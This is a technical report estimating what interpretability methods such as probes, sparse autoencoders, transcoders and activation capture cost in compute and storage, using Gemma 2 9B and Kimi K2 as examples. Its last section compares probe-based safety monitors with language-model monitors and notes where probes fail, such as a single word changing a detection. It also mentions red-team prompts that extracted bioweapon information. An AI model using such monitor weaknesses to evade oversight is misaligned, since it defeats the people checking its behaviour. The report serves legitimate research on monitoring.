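# What interpretability methods cost in compute as language models grow, and which analyses that rules out

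## The quantities that set the cost

Interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by reading or changing the numbers inside it. Today the network is usually a large language model. Developers train these models and can measure their outputs, but nobody designs the internal steps by hand. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this opacity as a risk in safety-critical uses and an obstacle to debugging.

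Interpretability methods differ enormously in how much compute they need. A linear classifier on a model's internal state adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model, while a learned dictionary that covers every layer can take a sizeable fraction of the compute used to train the model. These requirements also grow at different rates as models get larger. An analysis that runs overnight on a small model may need barely more compute on a model a hundred times larger, or it may need a data centre. The difference depends on how many weights the model applies to each token, how many it holds in total, how wide it is and how many layers it has.

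### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of d numbers. The vector then passes through L layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and d is its width. At any depth, the stream is the sum of everything that earlier components added, which makes it a natural place to study what the model has computed.

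Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP, or feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. Its several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own weights for selecting earlier tokens and copying information from them. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector to a larger width by matrix multiplication, applies a simple nonlinear function, and reduces the result to width d by another matrix multiplication. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token.

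An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. All the methods below work on activations.

### The methods

Probes and steering vectors both leave the model's weights unchanged. A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear function, that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen property of the text or of the model's state. A researcher adds a steering vector to the activations while the model runs, to change the model's behaviour.

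Activations are hard to read directly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a result of networks packing more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions. Sparse dictionaries address this problem. A sparse dictionary is a large learned set of directions, few of them active at once, that approximately rebuilds an activation or a layer's output. Its learned units are called latents (or features in some papers), and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The standard version, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rebuilds the same activations it takes as input. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on activations from several layers or models.

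In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many such replacements at once. Researchers use both methods to search for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour.

An attribution graph maps how the active latents influence each other and the output for one prompt. Building one requires a trained dictionary, so the total compute includes training the dictionary.

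### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. A forward pass, which runs the model on an input, consists almost entirely of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Each weight applied to a token takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model that applies N weights to a token uses about 2N FLOP on it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this estimate standard.

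The backward pass computes gradients: how much the output, or the error in it, would shift with a small change to each number inside the model. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives its cost from a single matrix. Let A hold the activations of T tokens and let B be a matrix of P × M weights. The forward product AB takes 2TPM FLOP. If G is the gradient of the error with respect to that product, the backward pass needs two more products of the same size:

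- AᵀG, the gradient for the weights, at 2TPM FLOP;
- GBᵀ, the gradient for the activations, which the layer below needs in its turn, also at 2TPM FLOP.

So a backward pass costs about 4N per token, and a training step costs 6N. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

The split in the backward pass matters more for interpretability than for training, because researchers who need only activation gradients can freeze the weights and skip computing AᵀG. A forward and a backward pass then take about 4N FLOPs per token instead of 6N.

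The rule omits the work of multiplying each token's vectors with those of every earlier token in the attention block, because this step involves no weights. This work grows with the context length S. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weights coding model, puts it at 6SdL FLOP per token in training, including 2SdL in the forward pass. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that, in a model of typical proportions, this step takes as much compute as all the weight multiplications when the context reaches 8d tokens. That estimate counts every pair of tokens. Counting only half of them, as *CWM* does because a token attends only to what precedes it, moves the crossover to 16d.

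Real designs can reach this crossover at shorter contexts. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the paper on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, reports that doubling the number of attention heads from 64 to 128 would increase the compute needed to run the model by 83 percent at a context of 128,000 tokens. If attention compute is proportional to the number of heads, the original 64 must already account for about 83 percent of the total at that length. 2N is a good estimate for prompts of a few thousand tokens, but it can be several times too low for a long agent transcript.

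### Two reference models

Two open models serve as examples. Gemma 2 9B, from Google DeepMind, is a dense model, which means it uses every weight to process every token. Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot AI built on the Kimi K2 base. The figures below come from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) and the Kimi Team's report. NVIDIA's model card, *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), confirms that the Thinking version has the same layers, width, heads and experts as the base model. The last three rows follow from the others.

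| Quantity | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9.24 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token (N) | 9.24 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Residual width (d) | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Layers (L) | 42 | 61 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 64 |
| Experts per layer | none | 384, with 8 active, plus 1 always active |
| MLP width | 14,336 | 2,048 per expert |
| Pre-training tokens (D) | 8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
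| Forward pass, per token | 18.5 billion FLOP | 65 billion FLOP |
| Pre-training compute (6ND) | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 18.5 GB | 2.1 TB |

The Gemma entry gives a feed-forward width of 14,336, half the 28,672 that the Gemma Team lists. The larger figure counts both input matrices of the gated MLP, and only 14,336 reproduces the published parameter count. Anyone who uses the listed figure to size a transcoder or count neurons will be off by a factor of two.

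Kaplan and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training Gemma 2 9B took about 5,100 petaflop/s-days, and training Kimi K2 took about 35,000.

These totals are approximate. Kaplan and colleagues leave the vocabulary embeddings out of N, which would lower Gemma's total to 4.0 × 10²³. The higher total is better here because Gemma also uses its 0.92 billion embedding weights to score every possible next token, which takes a full matrix multiplication. The attention term would add about 5 percent to K2's total at its main training context of 4,096 tokens, and at most 15 percent to Gemma's at 8,192.

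Distillation is a bigger omission. Gemma 2 9B learned to match the predicted probabilities of a larger model, and the Gemma Team's discussion of its experiments suggests that the teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. If the teacher scored all 8 trillion tokens, its forward passes used another 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as the student's whole training. A dictionary reported to take "10 percent of training compute" could therefore take only 5 percent if the teacher is counted. This report leaves the teacher out.

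For Kimi K2 Thinking, 3.0 × 10²⁴ is a lower bound because it covers only the base model's pre-training. It excludes the later training that turned the base model into a reasoning model, for which the NVIDIA model card gives no data.

K2 has 112 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but it applies only 3.5 times as many to each token, and its residual stream is exactly twice as wide. Moving from Gemma 2 9B to K2 therefore increases compute much less for a method that scales with the width of the residual stream than for one that scales with the total number of parameters.

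The pattern continues past K2, which is no longer the largest open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers, but the width is still 7,168.

### Why total parameters set the memory bill

Although K2 does only about as much arithmetic per token as a 33-billion-parameter model, it needs far more memory than the 65 GB that such a model's weights would take at 16 bits each. In every layer, the router selects eight of the 384 experts separately for each token, so even a one-page prompt uses nearly the whole model. If the router spreads its choices evenly, an expert has a 47 in 48 chance of not being used for a given token, and after 200 tokens only about 1.5 percent of a layer's experts would still be unused.

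Those experts also hold nearly all of K2's weights. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million in total. Sixty of the model's 61 layers have 385 experts each, including one that is always active, so the experts hold 1.02 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion weights. A single token passes through nine experts per layer, which amounts to 24 billion weights across the 60 layers. Attention, the embeddings and the one ordinary MLP make up most of the remaining active weights.

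Developers accept the extra memory use because it improves performance. The Kimi Team held the active parameters, and therefore the FLOP per token, constant and found that adding inactive experts kept lowering the model's error. To reach the same validation loss, a design with one in eight experts active needed 1.69 times as much training compute as a design with one in 48 active.

Storing weights at lower precision reduces the memory they need but not the number of operations per token. According to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot AI trained K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit weights in its mixture-of-experts components. The experts then take about 0.51 TB. If everything else stays at 16 bits, the total is roughly 0.55 TB, which still fills most of the memory of a server with eight 80 GB accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model).

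Interpretability methods that leave the model frozen need much less memory per parameter than training does. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts four numbers for every parameter during training: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages that the Adam optimiser maintains. Analysing a frozen model requires only the parameter.

Gradient methods lose some of that saving because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model counts about 20 vectors of width d per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. Storing these vectors for a 1,000-token prompt takes 6 GB on Gemma 2 9B and about 17 GB on K2. The K2 figure is rough because the count assumes a dense model. An analyst can reduce memory use by saving fewer vectors and recomputing the others, but this requires more arithmetic.

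### One-off, per-question and per-token costs

When a method uses compute matters as much as how much it uses. Training a dictionary takes compute once per model, before the researcher learns anything, and every later question can use the same dictionary until a new version of the model comes out. Finding a circuit takes compute for each question, since explaining how a model adds two numbers and how it refuses a request requires separate searches. Monitoring a deployed model takes compute for every token, for as long as the deployment lasts.

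Invented but plausible sizes show how these compare on Kimi K2. A monitor that adds 1 percent to the forward pass uses 0.65 billion FLOP per token, or 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over 10 trillion served tokens. A circuit search that runs 10,000 forward passes on a 1,000-token prompt takes 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or eleven minutes on the petaflop machine above, so 10,000 such searches would match the monitor's total. A dictionary that takes 1 percent of pre-training compute uses 3 × 10²² FLOP, between four and five times the monitor's total, because the two percentages are of different quantities.

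### Four resources

FLOP counts measure arithmetic, but often something else limits an analysis. Too little accelerator memory, for example, can prevent it entirely. Someone with a single 80 GB chip can wait longer for a slow computation, but K2's weights don't fit on that chip, so using them would require constantly loading parts of the model from slower storage.

Saved activations need far more storage than the text that produced them. At 16 bits per number, one residual-stream vector from K2 takes 14 kB, while the text of its token takes a few bytes. Memory bandwidth limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity an analysis can use. Multiplying one token's vector by a matrix takes only two operations for each weight the chip fetches from memory, so the chip spends most of its time waiting. In a batch of thousands of tokens, the chip uses each fetched weight for every token. Two analyses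 with the same FLOP count can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on whether the researcher can batch them. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic between chips, because tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts and back.

The last resource is the time it takes to read the results. A dictionary with a million latents contains a million unlabelled directions, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years. Researchers can instead have another language model do the reading, which takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is that model's parameter count.

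## Collecting and storing activations

Probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries all start from activations copied out of a running model. Collecting them takes modest computation, because a single forward pass computes every activation in the network. The volume of data is the harder problem, and it depends on choices the researcher makes before running the model.

### The storage formula

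A site is one place in the network where a researcher reads activations, such as the residual stream after layer 20. Each site yields one vector per token, so

storage = tokens × d × bytes per number × sites.

Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, gives a good check. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B take about 100 TiB at 32 bits per number. The formula gives 8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 TiB. (A TiB is about 10 percent larger than a terabyte and a PiB about 13 percent larger than a petabyte. Published figures mix the two systems.)

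The team read three sites in each layer: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output and the residual stream. That makes 126 sites in the 9B model and 78 in the narrower 2B model. For all these sites, the formula gives about 18 PiB, close to the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues report. Their total was about 20 PiB, because some dictionaries needed 16 billion tokens and others covered the 27B model. The next release, for the Gemma 3 models, took roughly five times as much, about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

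Model size enters the formula only through d. A vector from one site in Kimi K2 takes 14,336 bytes at 16 bits, the same as one from Gemma 2 9B at 32 bits, even though K2 has 112 times as many parameters.

Attention scores, the weights that each head places on earlier tokens, don't follow the formula. Each token has one score per head for every token before it, so the number of scores per token grows with the length of the context. At the thousandth token of a prompt, each K2 layer computes 64,000 scores, about nine times the number of values in the residual vector.

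### Storing or regenerating

The alternative to storage is to use each activation once, discard it, and run the model again next time. One pass over 8 billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.03 percent of the model's pre-training compute. That sounds negligible, but Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 dictionaries once the variants with different sparsity are included. A separate pass of that size for each would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, two-thirds of the pre-training compute. (This overstates the real saving somewhat, since many of the dictionaries used the smaller model or fewer tokens.)

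Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, except for teams that lack disk space or fast disks, or that know every training setting in advance and can train all their dictionaries from one stream. Storage suited their own work because they wanted to vary sparsity separately and retrain at will.

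DeepMind's finding may not hold for someone who rents GPUs and storage. If a GPU sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and costs $2 an hour, regenerating activations for the 8 billion tokens takes 103 GPU-hours, or about $200. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $2,300 for the first month, more than ten times as much. An organisation that buys hard drives at $20 per terabyte and uses them for five years pays a little over a dollar a day to store the same data, so DeepMind's finding looks about right in that case. These prices are assumptions, and anyone facing the choice would need to use their own.

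Larger models strengthen the case for storing activations instead of regenerating them, because each stored byte saves more compute. Regeneration takes 2N FLOP per token and storage takes d × bytes per value, so each stored byte saves 2N / (d × bytes per value) FLOP. That is 1.3 million FLOP for Gemma 2 9B at 32 bits and 4.5 million for K2 at 16 bits.

### Reading the data back

Stored activations are useful only if the disks can deliver them fast enough for training. A sparse autoencoder is a very shallow network, so each training step is short, but it reads whole vectors instead of the few bytes that identify a token. Lieberum and colleagues found that training one sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk.

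Their other figures give the same number. Eight TPUv3 chips (Google's accelerators) took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary with 131,000 latents. Each batch holds 59 MB, so the chips needed 1.2 GiB of data per second, and a run over 8 billion tokens needed that rate for a full day. A researcher who trains six dictionaries at different sparsities needs six times the bandwidth if each job reads the disks separately.

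The team had the training jobs share reads. For each site, several servers each held a slice of the data and kept a buffer of recent batches in memory, and all the training jobs for that site drew from those buffers. Jobs that fell behind could request batches they had missed. As a result, dictionaries were trained on the data in different orders, and not always on the same data, but Lieberum and colleagues thought the speed was well worth this compromise.

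They also shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million before training, because neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations and an unshuffled batch would contain long runs of them. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle would not help much but did not test this systematically.

### Compression and reuse

Gemma Scope stored activations as 32-bit numbers. Using 16 bits halves the storage with little loss, and some teams compress further. CLT-Forge, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, rounds each number to an 8-bit integer with one scale factor per layer, then compresses the result with zstd, a general-purpose compressor. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that this reduced the activations for a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5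 percent.

Those totals shouldn't be used directly in a budget. Going from 20 TB to 4 TB is a fivefold reduction, but Draye and colleagues report a maximum reduction of 3.6-fold. The 20 TB also matches storing only one 16-bit vector per layer (300 million tokens × 2,048 × 2 bytes × 16 layers is 19.7 TB), whereas a transcoder requires both the input and the output of every MLP. Storing both would take 39 TB before compression and about 11 TB after a 3.6-fold reduction.

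How much the 12.5 percent matters depends on what it measures. If it is the length of the error relative to the length of the vector, the squared error is only 1.6 percent of the vector's squared length, far less than the 20 to 30 percent of variance that the library's finished dictionaries fail to explain. If it is already a share of the variance, rounding loses about half as much variance as the dictionaries do. Training a small dictionary on each version of the data would show which case applies.

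Storing fewer activations and training on each one many times can save much more storage than compression. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. They trained dictionaries of four widths on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each total, they varied the share of activations that were unique from all of them down to one in 128, which made 96 runs. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the dictionary reproduces.

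Very small buffers reduced the explained variance. At the 128-million budget, the narrowest dictionary explained 64 percent of the variance when trained on fresh data throughout, but 58 percent when it cycled through one million activations. If a feature occurs with probability p, a buffer of U independent activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U, and the dictionary can't learn a missing feature however often the buffer is replayed. Beyond a certain buffer size, more unique data made almost no difference. The table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance at the largest budget. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB.

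| Latents | Unique activations | Passes over the buffer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

The required buffer grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. The smallest buffer in the table would fit in a server's main memory, which would also avoid the disk-read problem. Replay requires fewer forward passes too, because the language model processes only the unique tokens.

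The plateau also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen models, with other types of sparse autoencoder, and on mathematical text and Python code, although the mathematical text needed twice the buffer that the code did. Automated interpretability scores for the latents stayed high throughout. But Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once, did not measure total running time, and tested no dictionary wider than 128,000 latents. At that width the required buffer was still growing with the training budget, from 80 million activations at the middle budget to 160 million at the largest, so applying the 1,200 rule to a dictionary with millions of latents is a guess. The required buffer also depends on the tolerance. Halving it to 0.0025 doubled the buffer for three of the four widths at the middle budget.

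### A harvest from a trillion-parameter model

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking to train a sparse autoencoder. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes finished the collection in six hours.

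One node processing 14,000 tokens per second takes 59.5 hours to get through three billion tokens, and ten nodes take just under six hours. Either way, the total is 476 GPU-hours. At 65 billion FLOP per token, the forward passes used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train K2.

Each node therefore averaged 0.9 petaflop/s. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, but one NVIDIA H100 has a peak of about a petaflop/s at 16 bits, so eight chips of that class would have been running at 12 percent of capacity. At the 0.4 petaflop/s per chip assumed above for Gemma, we would have estimated 136 GPU-hours, less than a third of the actual number. For a large mixture-of-experts model split across eight chips, budgeting from measured throughput is much safer than budgeting from a FLOP count.

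The raw storage for one layer is 3 × 10⁹ × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 43 TB, so compression saved about a quarter. Storing all 61 layers would take 2.6 petabytes, or 2.0 petabytes with the same compression. This would need no extra forward passes, because the model computes every layer anyway, but it would mean buying more disk and saving 12 GB of activations per second on each node instead of 0.2 GB.

Goodfire argues that a useful dictionary takes tens of millions of tokens for a small model but billions for K2, because larger models encode more concepts and finer distinctions. This is compatible with the replay result, since a researcher who expects more concepts will train a wider dictionary. Goodfire reports no experiment on K2 with a smaller buffer, so nobody knows how much of the 33 TB was necessary.

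### Prefill and decoding

Goodfire's speed depended on collecting activations without generating text. A language model processes all the tokens in a prompt in one large batch, a phase called prefill, which is limited by the speed of arithmetic. It then generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Memory bandwidth limits this phase, called decoding. Serving many conversations at once helps, but decoding remains much slower per token than prefill.

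For most studies, researchers can collect activations after the model has finished writing. They let the model write its answers on an ordinary server, save the text, and then feed the transcripts back in as prompts. In a standard transformer, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prefill reproduces the activations of the original run, apart from small rounding differences. Goodfire prepared its transcripts this way.

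*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracked the hidden states of open models as they reasoned, and saved them during decoding. Saving slowed generation substantially, and the work took several weeks to months on a handful of GPUs. Collecting the states in a second pass over the finished transcripts would probably have saved much of that time. The stored files came to about 3 TB, a tenth of what Goodfire collected in six hours, though Goodfire used far more hardware.

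Monitoring or steering a live conversation requires access to activations during decoding. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system that records activations from every layer as the model writes. For a 1,500-token answer from a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the storage formula gives 1.97 GB per type of activation, which fits easily in GPU memory. They report 20 to 100 tokens per second on models of up to 70 billion parameters. This is fast enough for one conversation, but collecting 3 billion tokens at that speed would take between one and five years.

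### How fast inference breaks hooks

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a function the software calls when the model reaches a chosen layer. Hooks work well in simple research code, but large models run on inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, whose optimisations violate many of the assumptions behind hooks. Stock vLLM gives limited access to internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that lets researchers read and change more of them.

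Batching is the first problem, because it makes activations harder to match to their tokens. To keep the GPUs busy, the server merges requests and lays the tokens of unrelated documents end to end in one array. It also cuts long prompts into chunks that it runs separately. Suppose a 10,000-token document arrives in chunks of 4,096. The first token of the third chunk is at position 8,192 in the document, position 0 in the chunk, and another position in the array that the hook receives. Code that confuses these positions will run without an error and attach activations to the wrong words. Dictionary training might still work, because it never uses the positions, but anyone who later looked up which words activate a latent would get the wrong ones. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt would learn from the wrong vectors. Goodfire's code saves the document, chunk and offset with every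 capture and rebuilds the original sequences afterwards.

Splitting a model across GPUs creates a different error. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes a partial result, and the GPUs then add their partial results together. A hook that fires before the addition captures only one GPU's partial result. In the usual arrangement, a partial MLP output still has the full width d, so checking the array's shape won't reveal the mistake. A hook that fires afterwards on all eight GPUs saves eight identical copies, which would have turned Goodfire's 43 TB into 344 TB. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the addition, when the vector was complete. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general solution, used in the capture system DMI-Lib. Each GPU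 saves its own piece with a label recording where it belongs, so that the pieces can be joined later.

Other optimisations make the data inaccessible by ordinary means. Servers often record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it without involving the CPU, so an ordinary Python hook can't run. Goodfire did without CUDA graphs, which mostly speed up decoding. FlashAttention, the standard way to compute attention quickly, processes the scores in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory. To read them, *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies FlashAttention to save the scores above a threshold.

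### Getting the data off the GPU

A simple hook pauses the model while copying each activation to the CPU. Goodfire and Yu et al. avoid this pause in similar ways. Both first copy the activation to a spare region of GPU memory, which takes very little time, and let the model continue. A separate process then moves the data to the CPU, and another writes it to disk.

With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by an average of 3.6 percent, compared with 47 percent for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 62 percent for NNsight, a popular research library. On a live server handling one request per second, an early version of the vLLM plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token.

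However, no software can exceed the bandwidth of the link between GPU and CPU. Yu and colleagues found that during prefill, when the model produces activations fastest, a small set of hooks slowed it by 13 to 32 percent. Turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention scores, slowed it by 575 to 726 percent. A larger buffer only delayed the backlog. In a separate test, skipping some requests cut the slowdown from 692 to 56 percent but left the record incomplete. If the system always skips the newest requests when it is busy, the remaining sample may not represent the traffic.

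Reading activations can also slightly change the model's output. Yu and colleagues found that most hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on the attention queries and keys altered it at 16-bit precision, because they forced the GPU to write out and round numbers it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. This hardly matters for dictionary learning, but it could confuse someone trying to reproduce an exact transcript.

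### Choosing the text

Activations collected without technical errors can still come from the wrong text. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the distribution of the Gemma 1 pre-training data, which suits a base model. But people use chat models for conversations, where other activations are common. So for the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took user prompts from two public datasets, had the models write the responses, and fine-tuned the existing dictionaries on the result.

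Gemma Scope excluded the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text when training its dictionaries, so a researcher who applies one to a whole prompt should skip those positions too. Web text lacks the long chains of thought that make up most of the output of a reasoning model such as K2 Thinking. Generating them requires slow decoding before the fast harvest can begin, and the 476 GPU-hours do not include that decoding.

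## Probes and steering vectors

Linear probes and steering vectors are the uses of an activation that take the least compute. Both rely on a single direction in the activation's d-dimensional space. A linear probe measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and a steering vector pushes it further that way.

### The cost of one direction

A linear probe multiplies an activation h of length d by a weight vector w of the same length, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. That takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d FLOP per token. Steering replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. Since αw is the same for every token, the researcher can compute it once, which leaves d additions per token. The model's forward pass uses 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

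| | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, per token | 18.5 billion FLOP | 65 billion FLOP |
| Linear probe (2d) | 7,168 FLOP | 14,336 FLOP |
| Probe as a share of the forward pass | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Steering vector (d) | 3,584 FLOP | 7,168 FLOP |
| Steering as a share of the forward pass | 1 in 5.2 million | 1 in 9.1 million |

In a dense transformer, N grows roughly with L × d², so a probe's share of the compute shrinks as the model gets deeper and wider. A separate probe on each of K2's 61 layers would take about 870,000 FLOP per token, or 1/75,000 of the forward pass's compute. A thousand probes at one layer, each for a different property, would take 0.02 percent. The weights of one K2 probe take up 14 kB, so memory is not an obstacle either.

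To judge a whole prompt, a probe has to combine readings from many tokens. The simplest way is to average the activations and take a single dot product at the end, which needs only d additions per token. An attention probe learns two vectors, v to score each token and q to decide how much that token's score counts:

score = Σ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

This takes two dot products per token, or 4d FLOP. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a live conversation, the probe can update its score for each new token without going back over the earlier ones. The score is a ratio of two sums, so the software can keep both running totals and add one term to each. The compute per token then stays the same however long the conversation gets.

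### Fitting a direction

To find a steering vector, researchers usually collect two sets of texts, one that shows the property and one that doesn't, and subtract one average activation from the other:

w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probes and steering methods, used 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that incorporated the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other 72 were ordinary responses from the model under study, reused for every concept. If each example has 200 tokens, running all 144 through K2 takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about two seconds at one petaflop/s.

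Most probes are instead trained with logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually by gradient descent. Each pass over the data takes about 4d FLOP per activation vector, half for the prediction and half for the gradient. At K2's width, 200 passes over 70,000 vectors take 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about as much as running K2 on six tokens. Nearly all the compute therefore goes into the forward passes that produce the vectors.

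Those 70,000 vectors are at the high end. Anthropic used about that many prompts for the probes described below, while Kramár and colleagues used 3,175. If the 70,000 prompts averaged 500 tokens, K2 would process 35 million tokens, a little over 1 percent of the tokens in Goodfire's harvest. At the speed Goodfire measured, this would take one node of eight GPUs 42 minutes.

The number of examples depends mostly on how many forms the property takes in text, and little on the size of the model. For a fixed set of examples, moving from Gemma 2 9B to K2 doubles the compute for the regression and multiplies that for the forward passes by only 3.5.

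Wider activations make overfitting easier. With 1,000 examples in 7,168 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights when they fit a probe by regression. The difference of means doesn't involve a search over weights, so it is safer when examples are few.

### Probes against language-model monitors

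The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that judges each conversation, which takes a full forward pass of that model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic, which adds about 25 percent to the cost of serving Sonnet.

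In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors on conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' performance was comparable to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

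McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors, and the formulas give a similar figure. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so a linear probe on it takes 16,384 FLOP per token. A monitor with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion FLOP per token, about a million times as much. For a monitor with 1 billion parameters, the ratio falls to about 120,000.

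All these ratios apply only when the large model is already running, so that its activations require no extra compute. Using the probe to scan an archive of old conversations would mean first running Llama-3.3-70B over them, which would take almost nine times as much compute as running the 8-billion-parameter monitor.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many high-stakes conversations when false alarms must be rare. This matters in deployment, where almost all traffic is harmless and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question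 with "emergency" deleted. As few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe's accuracy, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models these extra examples, which might have improved them as much.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how well probes on a large Claude model detect prompts that try to extract instructions for biological weapons. They compared the probes with separately trained classifiers that take 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 percent as much compute to run as that model. The test set included 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers who had succeeded in getting harmful answers. They measured detection only at false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, the range that matters for a product.

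The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined tokens. A probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest classifier. The successful version kept a running average of the token scores, in which each new token counted for half, and took its highest value. Its performance fell between those of the 2 percent and 9 percent classifiers. A probe on the last token of an added question, which asked whether the prompt was harmful, did about as well. But the large model has to process the question, so 30 extra tokens after a 1,000-token prompt add 3 percent to the compute for the forward pass, far more than the probe itself adds.

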